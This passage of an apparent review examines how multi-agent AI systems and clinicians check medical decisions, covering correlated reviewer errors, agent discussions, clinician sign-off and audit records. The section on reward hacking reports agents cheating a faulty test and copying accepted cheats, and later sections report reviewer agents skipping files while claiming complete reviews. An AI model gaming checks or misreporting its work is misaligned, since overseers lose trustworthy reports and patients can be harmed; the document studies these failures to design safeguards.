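Reviewers also raise false alarms. If the single reviewer with the blind spot objects to 10% of the 900 correct plans, it raises 90 false alarms and 40 correct ones, so only about 31% of its alarms are correct.

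The table assumes that an objection from either reviewer stops a plan, and that outside the blind spot their mistakes are unrelated.

| Reviewers | Wrong plans that get through | Share of approved plans that are wrong | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | – |
| One, no shared blind spot | 20 | 2.4% | 47% |
| One, shared blind spot | 60 | 6.9% | 31% |
| Two, both with the blind spot | 52 | 6.7% | 22% |
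| Two, only one with the blind spot | 12 | 1.6% | 34% |

With a shared blind spot, the first approval lowers the chance that a plan is wrong from 10% to 6.9%. A second approval from a similar reviewer lowers it only to 6.7%, and adding that reviewer raises false alarms from 90 to 171.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The figure of one half is invented, but shared errors are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer errors, but a reviewer of similar accuracy may miss a larger share of them.

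The overlap was even greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Models also tend to accept their own errors more often than other models' errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a test on questions about medical images in which the researchers hid which model had written each answer. Every model was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written it, so hiding the author isn't enough to make a review independent.

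Even without a shared blind spot, a reviewer may do worse than the one in the example. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, reviewed matched pairs of correct and incorrect code. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect versions. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The rates may not apply to medicine, because these were programming tasks and the reviewers had limited information, but the results show that a capable model isn't necessarily a capable reviewer.

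### MedAgentAudit: what happens inside medical discussions

*MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of false consensus in medicine, examined six systems in which agents discuss medical questions, including MedAgents and MDAgents. It looked at how the agents reached their answers as well as whether the answers were right. The figures below come from the latest version of the paper unless stated otherwise.

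The researchers began with 3,600 logs of agents' discussions. GPT-5.2 read a sample of 720 and labelled the errors it found, and two clinical experts merged the labels into ten types of failure. Some occur before any discussion, such as misreading a scan. Others arise while the agents talk, such as leaving a contradiction unresolved, or when a final agent combines their opinions. The experts then labelled more logs separately. They agreed substantially (a score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement) and found no new types.

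Next, the researchers ran each of the six systems on 100 questions from each of six datasets, repeating the questions with each of four language models, for a total of 14,400 cases. An automatic auditor, built on Gemini 3 Flash, read the discussions at set points and recorded whether each type of failure had occurred.

To validate the auditor, Gu and colleagues chose 20 instances it had flagged and 20 it had not for each type of failure. Three clinical experts judged each instance without seeing the auditor's verdict, and their majority judgment was used. The experts confirmed 152 of the 200 flags and found six failures among the 200 unflagged instances. The auditor therefore rarely missed a failure, but about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

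The last column of this table shows three of the main rates, corrected using the experts' verdicts. The corrected rates are approximate because each correction is based on only 20 flags.

| Failure | Auditor's rate | Flags the experts confirmed | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents repeat their initial views without adding anything | 98.42% | 17 of 20 | About 84% |
| Final agent trusts a role title or impressive wording without checking the facts (authority bias) | 28.76% | 13 of 20 | About 19% |
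| Incorrect majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 of 20 | About 4% |

If agents mostly restate their first views, three rounds of agreement are hardly better evidence than one. This repetition does no harm when every agent starts with the right answer.

The low rate for suppressed minorities offers limited reassurance because it is calculated over all cases, including the many in which all the agents agree from the start and there is no minority to suppress. A system could suppress nearly every correct dissenter and still have an overall rate of 5%.

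An earlier version of the paper reported much higher figures for this failure, with averages of 24% to 38% across the six systems. Other papers still quote them. The two versions used different models, auditors and ways of counting, so the drop doesn't show that the systems improved. Citations should state which version a figure comes from.

The discussions had little consistent effect on accuracy. Across 144 comparisons with a single model answering alone, the group did better in 57, equally well in 17 and worse in 70. The largest gain was 10 percentage points and the largest loss was 14. Most scores are based on 100 questions, so small differences may be due to chance. Groups using Gemini 3 Flash beat the single model in all six comparisons on MedXpertQA, a set of very hard questions. On the easier MedQA, where most single models scored above 90%, groups did worse in 16 of 24 comparisons.

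Every agent in a run used the same model, so the study shows what can go wrong when agents have the most in common. A group that mixes models might behave differently. The cases were exam-style questions, and none of the agents could place an order.

### Cognitive Core: 11 insurance appeals

A system can't avoid every error, but it can try to pass doubtful decisions to a person. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, tested this idea on appeals against insurers' refusals to pay for treatment. His system, Cognitive Core, drafts a decision, challenges the draft in a separate step, and judges in another step whether the challenge found a real weakness. It then decides whether the case needs a human before the decision takes effect.

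He compared it with two systems built from ordinary prompts. All three could uphold the refusal, overturn all or part of it, or send it back to the insurer because of a procedural fault. He also counted silent errors, which are wrong decisions that no human would have reviewed.

| System | Correct, as reported | Correct, counting the paper's case results | Silent errors, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
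| Cognitive Core | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0 |
| ReAct prompt | 6 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 5 |
| Plan-and-Solve prompt | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 6 |

The paper's case-by-case results show one more silent error for each prompt-based system than its totals report. The comparison is also uneven because the two prompts gave the model no way to ask for human review, so any mistake these systems made was bound to be silent.

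Cognitive Core's count of zero silent errors is based on only four decisions. According to the case results, it stopped the other seven of the 11 cases for a human, including both that it got wrong. All three systems got three of those four decisions right. The four weren't a random sample, because Seck chose the 11 cases to expose failures that his design was meant to prevent. Even if they were, the true error rate among unreviewed decisions could be as high as about 53%.

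One of the wrong decisions shows why disagreement is worth recording. The patient's surgery covered two levels of the spine, and only one met the insurer's criteria. Cognitive Core first decided, correctly, to overturn part of the refusal. After the attacking step challenged that decision, the system wrongly changed it to a full overturn. When that draft also failed, the repeated disagreement correctly marked the case as doubtful, and the system sent it to a human.

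### When agents copy a way around the check

In the cases so far, agents agreed on a wrong answer because of poor knowledge or reasoning. They can also copy a method of getting past the reviewer. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded.

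Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In the main series of experiments, which used one OpenAI model, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

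Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against other agents copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 also cheated, although nearly all of them saw that the reviewer had rejected it. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance.

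Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

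All the tasks involved programming, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages can't be applied to hospitals. But a clinical planner can face a similar situation. In ClinGuard's load test, the patient records lacked forms that the rules required, so no honest proposal could pass. Suppose a planner in that position writes that a screening took place when it didn't, and the gate checks only that the statement is present. If later planners can read the accepted proposal, they may copy the false statement for other patients.

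The experiments suggest some precautions. Planners shouldn't see other planners' proposals, including rejected ones, unless they need them, although Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading. Each patient should also get a fresh session. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated on 39%. Finally, a planner needs an accepted way to report that it can't meet a rule, and someone has to fix the rule or supply the missing form.

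### Making agreement more informative

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, argues that running one flawed check through several models doesn't multiply confidence as independent trials would. It recommends separating, among other things, the authority to accept work, the writing of requirements and the methods of checking. The evidence for some of the measures below is much stronger than for others.

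#### Use different models

Groups that mix models from different companies have done somewhat better at diagnosis. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* compared groups of three agents on 498 rare-disease cases. The mixed group, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranked the right diagnosis first in 39.3% of cases, compared with 36.6% for the best group from one company and 37.6% for the best single model. On 165 complex case reports, the mixed group beat the best single-company group by only 0.6 points. It also sometimes dropped one agent's correct diagnosis when the other two agreed on a wrong one.

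Agents from different vendors can still make the same errors. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which two copies of one model worked in sequence. On tasks where at least one copy failed, both failed 90% of the time. Changing the model reduced this overlap, but changing only the vendor did not.

Even a reviewer that uses a different model from the planner misses many errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), such reviewers found 35% to 58% of factual errors and only 9% to 31% of errors that depended on the context in which the work would be used. Before choosing a reviewer, a hospital should give it plans that the planner is known to have got wrong and count how many it approves, which directly measures the errors that both agents miss.

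#### Give the reviewer its own access to the source data

A reviewer can be useful even if it uses the same model as the planner. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that the reviewer can find evidence the first agent missed by concentrating on one claim, looking up the source again or repeating a calculation.

There is fairly good evidence that a separate critic can find errors another agent misses, though it comes from software work. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a separate critic raised scores by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.9 to 6.6 on another, while increasing costs by no more than 25%. In two examples, the critic ran a test that the first agent had overlooked and showed that agent the failure. Asking an agent to recheck its own work gained little for the extra cost.

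A reviewer agent with access to the patient's record may still not read it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In most of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Software should therefore log which entries the reviewer opens and refuse its approval if the reviewer hasn't opened the ones the plan depends on. The same paper cites tests in which agents flagged 91% of explicit errors from faulty tools but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. A potassium result from the wrong patient would be an error of the second kind.

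#### Collect first opinions separately

Each agent should record its opinion and evidence before it sees anyone else's. This keeps agents from deferring to one another at the start and preserves a correct minority view that might disappear in discussion. In the study by Choi, Zhu and Li, a vote on five agents' opening answers was more accurate than their debate.

A reviewer could, for example, read the patient's record and propose a dose range before it sees the planner's dose. The extra step takes time, so it suits high-risk decisions better than routine renewals. It also can't remove errors that come from the models themselves. Models can answer separately and still choose the same wrong option, as happened in the Colombian law test.

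#### Show dissent to the clinician

A vote discards information that a clinician could use. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, although the majority was right on only 84.3%. With 15 models and a few options per question, some model will often be right by luck, so a clinician can't simply trust the dissenter. But a split is a sign that the question needs a closer look.

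*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* recommends warning users when agents disagree strongly. The screen should also show the dissenting agent's reason and a link to its evidence. A doctor can check "one agent found a second interacting drug, prescribed on Tuesday" much more easily than "one of three agents disagrees". None of these studies tested whether such a display helps clinicians make better decisions, and people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion (automation bias) could weaken its effect.

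#### Investigate when approval nears 100%

A reviewer may approve almost everything because the planner is very good or because it has stopped checking. *TeamBench* (2026), a test of agents with separate roles, found that some reviewers approved work carelessly and some simply repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete. When reviewers gave a verdict, their false-accept rate was 49.4%. They often gave no verdict, which a clinical system should treat as a refusal.

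ClinGuard's circuit breaker monitors for unusual agreement between planner and reviewer, but nobody has shown that this signal catches real failures. It would also miss many shared blind spots. In the example of 1,000 plans, the reviewer approves 83% when it shares no blind spot with the planner and 87% when it does, so an alarm set at 98% would not go off in either case.

Clinicians should therefore read a sample of the approved plans when the approval rate is high. The hospital can also test the reviewer on plans with known errors, in a system where the executor can't carry them out. It shouldn't rely on a model to invent those errors. *Bounded Loops* warns that a model may omit a case from its own work and then write a check that doesn't look for it. The model could leave the same case out of the test errors.

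## Placing the clinician's review

Agents that check one another will still approve some wrong plans, so for high-risk decisions the last check is a clinician's sign-off. This check can also fail if the clinician is rushed or trusts the software too much. A hospital can place the review at four points in the work, each with its own drawbacks and typical failure.

### Four positions for the clinician

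| Position | What the clinician does | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | Approves every step before it takes effect | Constant interruptions, and patients wait | Approves out of habit |
| After a batch of work | Reads the finished work and releases it | Long documents to read | Overlooks what the agents left out |
| Only on escalation | Decides the cases that agents pass on | Someone must always be available | Never sees errors that the agents didn't notice |
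| As decision-maker, checked by an agent | Decides, then reads the agent's objections | The full time of ordinary care, plus the check | The agent agrees with the clinician's mistake |

Clinicians have the most control when they review each action before it happens. In the warfarin case, the dose can't change until the doctor signs. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar rule at K Health, a virtual clinic whose chatbot interviews patients and suggests treatments. A physician must review every prescription before it goes out.

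Each action adds to the clinician's workload, though. At Alan Health, a telehealth platform, a general practitioner must rate each reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. Such a service can handle only as many conversations as its doctors can follow. A clinician who has approved 50 correct steps in a row may also not read the next one carefully.

Reviewing an agent's actions in batches interrupts clinicians less often, but it is safe only if the actions can wait or staff can undo them. A doctor who finds a wrong referral at the end of the day can withdraw it, but can't take back a tablet the patient has swallowed. For high-risk work, the batch should therefore contain only proposed actions. Omissions are the main danger, because nothing on the page draws attention to a question the agent never asked.

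ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India, answers the questions it can and sends only the rest to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. This saves clinicians a lot of time, but they never see the wrong answers that the chatbot gave confidently.

Whether escalation is worse than reading everything depends on how well the agents choose what to escalate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. A clinician who reads all 1,000 in a hurry might catch a third of the errors, so 33 get through. Now suppose the agents escalate 100 proposals, including 30 of the wrong ones, and the clinician has time to catch 24. Then 26 errors get through, 20 of which no clinician ever saw. But if the escalated proposals include only 15 wrong ones and the clinician catches 12, 38 errors get through. To find out which of these two cases it is closer to, the hospital needs clinicians to read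 a random sample of the proposals that the agents did not escalate.

#### An agent that checks the clinician

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested the fourth position with 70 US doctors and six written cases. In one group, the doctors wrote their answers first, and a customised GPT-4 then compared them with its own. The doctors' average score rose from 75% to 82% after they revised their answers. A second group saw the AI's answer before giving their own and scored 85%, which was not significantly different from the first group's 82%. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of the first group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

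The AI was less independent when it answered after the doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. This happened even though the researchers had told the AI to disregard the doctor's answer. Software can prevent this by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI has recorded its own.

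The check can also mislead a clinician who was right. After the doctors read the AI's comments, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%.

#### Matching the position to the risk

A hospital can place the clinician's review at different points for different tasks. Drafting a referral needs a clinician only if the case is escalated. Routine renewals and scan orders need sign-off, but a doctor can review them in batches a few times a day. Changes to an anticoagulant dose also need sign-off, and each needs a separate review. The clinician decides whether to withdraw treatment, and an agent can at most check the facts behind that decision against the record.

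### g-AMIE: one review after the consultation

Google's g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE") is the most fully reported example of review after a batch. It interviews patients by text but must not give them individual medical advice (a diagnosis or recommendation specific to the patient). A doctor gives the advice later, so no doctor has to be present during the interview.

The system has three agents, built on the model Gemini 2.0 Flash:

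- The **dialogue agent** takes the patient's history, draws up a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. It then summarises what it has heard so that the patient can correct it.
- The **guardrail agent** reads each reply before the patient does. If it finds individual advice, it rewrites the reply, with up to three attempts.
- The **note agent** writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format that covers what the patient reported (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient.

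The guardrail agent is a reviewer that can stop an action, because everything must pass it before reaching the patient. Its task is hard to define. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations and agreed on only 80% of them. The model matched the final labels 96% of the time, but the researchers had tuned its instructions on conversations from the same set.

After the interview, the doctor opens a screen called the clinician cockpit, which ten outpatient doctors helped design. It shows the full transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The doctor can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

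#### The comparison with clinicians

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with patient actors. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians, 20 in each group, worked by text under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note. Another 20 primary care doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them. Independent doctors then rated the results.

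| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Overseeing doctor sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Another copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the diagnoses in the first row by comparing them with the known answers. The independent doctors also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses higher, so its lead doesn't depend only on the AI scorer. g-AMIE did less well on treatment and follow-up than on diagnosis. By the same automatic scoring, its plans covered 38.5% of the recommended next steps, compared with 32.9% and 34.1% for the two groups of clinicians.

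These results are weak evidence of how the clinicians would do in their own practices. The clinicians had no training in this way of working, and doctors in particular are used to telling patients what they think. Stutz and Harris (2025) say in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text. However, the consultation times came from an earlier study with different doctors, and the saving depends on how often the doctor has to see the patient anyway. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE wrote more.

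#### When the doctors' edits made things worse

The doctors' edits did not improve g-AMIE's diagnoses in 93.3% of the 60 scenarios, including 21.7% in which they made the diagnoses worse. The diagnoses therefore got better in four scenarios, stayed about the same in 43 and got worse in 13.

If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as four to 13 would happen by chance about one time in 20. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that doctors' edits generally do harm. Edits improved the diagnoses more often for the early-career doctors (20% of scenarios) and for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (16.7%).

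This may be partly because g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, which left less room for improvement and more for decline. The overseeing doctors also had only the conversation that g-AMIE had already analysed. They couldn't examine the patient, phone with a question or see a new test result.

Many edits also had other aims. Doctors often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons given for the diagnoses, and added warnings about when a patient needed more urgent care. They also consistently corrected invented details. In one note, g-AMIE had left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A rating of the diagnoses doesn't capture everything such edits achieve. Even so, the independent raters thought the doctors had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

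The study is good evidence against assuming that a doctor who rewrites a diagnosis from a transcript will usually improve it, but much weaker evidence for removing the doctor. Sixty scenarios are too few to show how often a doctor would stop a rare, fatal mistake, and the count of better and worse diagnoses treats a small improvement the same as a prevented death. Comparing edited and unedited notes also leaves out the value of a doctor refusing to send a message, which happened in four of g-AMIE's scenarios. Live studies, such as those of AMIE and at the clinic group Penda Health, can measure what happens to real patients.

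In the meantime, a hospital could let doctors correct facts and add warnings easily, but ask them for a short reason when they change the leading diagnosis. An agent could then show the doctor any evidence in the transcript that supports the original diagnosis. This would combine review after a batch with an agent that checks the clinician, though Vedadi and colleagues did not test it.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

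The overseeing doctors sometimes changed diagnoses that were better left alone. Automation bias leads to the opposite mistake, accepting a wrong suggestion. Researchers can measure this bias by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

#### The trial with AI-trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

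Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the difference on those cases was probably closer to 28 points, assuming both groups did equally well on the others. The doctors could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

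The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows only that wrong advice is worse than right advice. In a simulation described in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

#### Faulty messages that doctors sent

Requiring a clinician to press "send" doesn't guarantee a careful review. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors dealt with 18 patient messages. An AI had drafted a reply to each message, and four drafts contained errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. Medical Economics reported that all but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply.

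More than one draft in five was faulty in this test. If errors are rarer in daily use, doctors may become less watchful, because almost every draft they check will be fine.

#### Does experience protect clinicians?

An earlier study of mammograms suggests that experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced radiologists' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were wrong unusually often, so the size of the drop may be different with a real product.

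Newer results are mixed. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations lowered the accuracy of 111 medical students, while correct ones brought no significant gain. The students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes research in which doctors' accuracy held steady when a persuasive explanation accompanied wrong advice, while laypeople's fell by about 21%. Students and laypeople therefore aren't good stand-ins for doctors, though doctors aren't reliably immune to wrong advice.

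Review can also work well when the errors are visible. The 2026 review *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Garbled sentences are easy to spot, but the paper warns that omissions are harder because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

### The case for leaving the doctor out

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026) favours giving AI more authority and argues that human correction is likely to worsen AI's performance. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises the evidence behind this claim. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but lowered them when the AI was better. In one study of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 alone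 scored a median of 92%, while doctors using it scored a median of 76%.

The trial by Everett and colleagues partly answers this, because it used the same written cases and scoring as the GPT-4 study but gave doctors a system designed to set out agreements and disagreements instead of an ordinary chatbot. Doctors using this system averaged 82% to 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A better design may therefore remove much of the loss, although the doctors in the later trial also had more experience with AI. The doctors didn't beat the AI alone, so the trial doesn't show that their involvement improved its answers.

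Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulations, in which someone has already collected the facts. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies to the *JAMA* article that medicine's decades of work on quality improvement are a reason for caution. A clinician at the bedside can notice that a patient looks far worse than the record suggests, and a test that gives the doctor and the AI the same text can't measure the value of that observation.

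When an action has a correct answer that becomes known later, a hospital can test whether the clinician's review makes decisions more accurate. During a trial period, it can record the agents' proposal and the clinician's final decision, then count how often each was right. If the clinicians' decisions are right less often, the hospital should change the review before it considers removing it, because the screen, the workload or the training may be at fault.

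### What a meaningful sign-off needs

A recorded approval shows only that someone pressed a button. To carry out a real check, the clinician needs enough time, the original evidence, a view of any disagreement, the power to refuse, and a queue short enough to make this possible. The clinician who signs may also be legally liable for the result, so it is unfair to ask for a signature without these conditions.

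#### Enough time to read the case

Software can log how long each case was open and compare that time with the length of the text. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word note takes two and a half minutes to read, so a sign-off after 20 seconds is a warning sign. The log can't prove that anyone read the note, since a clinician can leave it open during a phone call. The log is more useful for spotting an overloaded team than for judging individuals.

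Shorter notes help as well. In interviews, the doctors who oversaw g-AMIE said that editing the notes was mentally demanding, partly because they felt they were writing for patients, colleagues and billing staff at once. They asked for bullet points instead of long paragraphs, and for the screen to show the clinical setting, such as an emergency department.

#### Source evidence on the screen

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people rely more on a machine's suggestion when the suggestion is harder to check. The doctor in the warfarin case should therefore see the INR result and the antibiotic prescription directly, or be able to open them with one click. In g-AMIE's cockpit, a doctor who reads the transcript can find the abdominal pain that the note left out.

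An explanation written by the AI is a poor substitute for independent evidence, such as a laboratory result, because it comes from the same source as the mistake. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a biased response from a model, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

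To help the doctor catch omissions, the screen can also list what the agents did not check. If it lists prescriptions from other clinics as unavailable, for example, the doctor knows to ask the patient about them.

#### Visible dissent

A randomised trial published in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, provides some evidence that doctors benefit from seeing how uncertain an AI's recommendations are. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations.

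The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped. It also didn't show doctors the dissenting model's reason and evidence, which would give them more information than a traffic light.

#### The power to refuse

g-AMIE's cockpit offered two choices, to send the message or request a follow-up. The doctors wanted more, such as calling the patient themselves, ordering a test before deciding, or sending the patient straight to emergency care. When neither button fits the case, a doctor may choose the less bad one, and the record will then show an approval that the doctor didn't fully mean.

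Refusing should take no more effort than approving. If approval needs one click and refusal needs a form with six fields, tired clinicians will approve more. The hospital also has to decide who takes over a refused case, and it shouldn't reward clinicians for the number of cases they clear.

### How many reviews one doctor can handle

Software can write proposals much faster than doctors can read them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system where an AI drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never received a response. The 75 professionals in the study used only 19.4% of the drafts, and the unused ones added to their reading. In the pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians also used few drafts, edited nearly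 all those they sent, and did not consistently save time, although many felt less burdened. Errors in AI drafts can also take up doctors' time, according to researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

A hospital can estimate the queue before it switches the system on. Suppose one doctor is always on review duty, in eight-hour shifts, and each review takes 4.5 minutes on average. *For the record* reports this average for clinicians editing draft notes in simulation. If 100 proposals arrive per shift, reviewing them takes 450 of the 480 minutes, so one doctor seems to be enough.

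But proposals don't arrive evenly, and some take longer than others. If *u* is the share of the time that the doctor is busy, a standard formula for a single queue gives the average wait before a review begins:

average wait = average review time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

The formula gives long-run averages. It assumes that proposals arrive at random and that review times vary widely, following an exponential distribution.

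| Proposals per shift | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56% | 6 minutes |
| 80 | 75% | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 94% | 68 minutes |
| 110 | More than 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 80 to 100 proposals adds 25% to the work but makes the wait five times as long. This calculation also leaves out the doctor's breaks and telephone calls, so the real limit is lower.

A doctor under pressure can shorten the queue by reading faster. Cutting each review from 4.5 to 3.75 minutes would bring the average wait for 100 proposals back to about 13 minutes. Few people would notice the missing 45 seconds, but the doctor might have used them to open the medication list. If the agents produced 200 proposals per shift, a doctor who never paused would have 2.4 minutes for each.

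Reducing the number of proposals that need a signature is safer. If 40 of the 100 are low-risk and can go ahead without one, the doctor can spend six minutes on each of the other 60, and the average wait is 18 minutes. Urgent cases should still go to the front of the queue, since some waits are much longer than the average.

The hospital should also set a maximum length for the queue. When the queue reaches that length, the orchestrator should stop the agents from starting non-urgent work and call in a second clinician.

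## Keeping a record from which a decision can be reconstructed

After a patient is harmed, an investigator has to work out what happened from whatever the system stored at the time. Suppose the man on warfarin has a serious bleed ten days after his dose change, and the investigator finds he was also taking another drug that interacts with it. The drug may have been missing from his chart. The chart may have listed it, but the planner never retrieved that entry, or retrieved it and ignored it. Or the drug may have been on the doctor's screen and the doctor overlooked it. Each fault has a different remedy, and the investigator can tell them apart only with a detailed audit record.

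### What the record should contain

| Investigator's question | What to store |
|---|---|
| What did the system know at the time? | The patient data it retrieved, the time, and any sources it couldn't reach |
| Which version ran? | The versions of each model, its instructions, its tools and the hospital's rules |
| Who proposed the action? | The agent's identity, the full proposal and the options it rejected |
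| Who checked it? | Each check and its result, any objections, and the corrections that followed |
| What was the clinician shown? | The screen as it appeared, what the clinician opened and changed, and the clinician's name |
| What was actually done? | The exact request sent, the ordering system's reply, and any later cancellation |

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar list from work on compliance: the agent's identity, the human who authorised the action, the data accessed, the operation, the result of the policy check, and the time. Software should write each entry when the event happens, because a system that waits until the end of a job has no record of it if it crashes halfway.

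That list covers who approved an action but not what the approver saw. ClinGuard's published fields don't store the clinician's screen either, and its sample sign-off gives a role, a status and a time but no name. A hospital should record both the name and the screen, because a doctor who signed a summary that left out the second drug is in a very different position from one who had the drug on the screen.

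### ClinGuard's ledger, step by step

ClinGuard stores its records in a ledger, a log that software can add to but not edit. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a fixed formula computes from a piece of data, much like a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Each action goes through five steps:

1. **Freeze the input.** Software retrieves the patient's data, records the time and computes a hash of the result. This happens before the planner proposes anything, so the reviewer judges the plan by what the system knew at that moment.
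2. **Hash each stage.** The software also computes hashes of the planner's proposal, the reviewer's verdict and the action itself.
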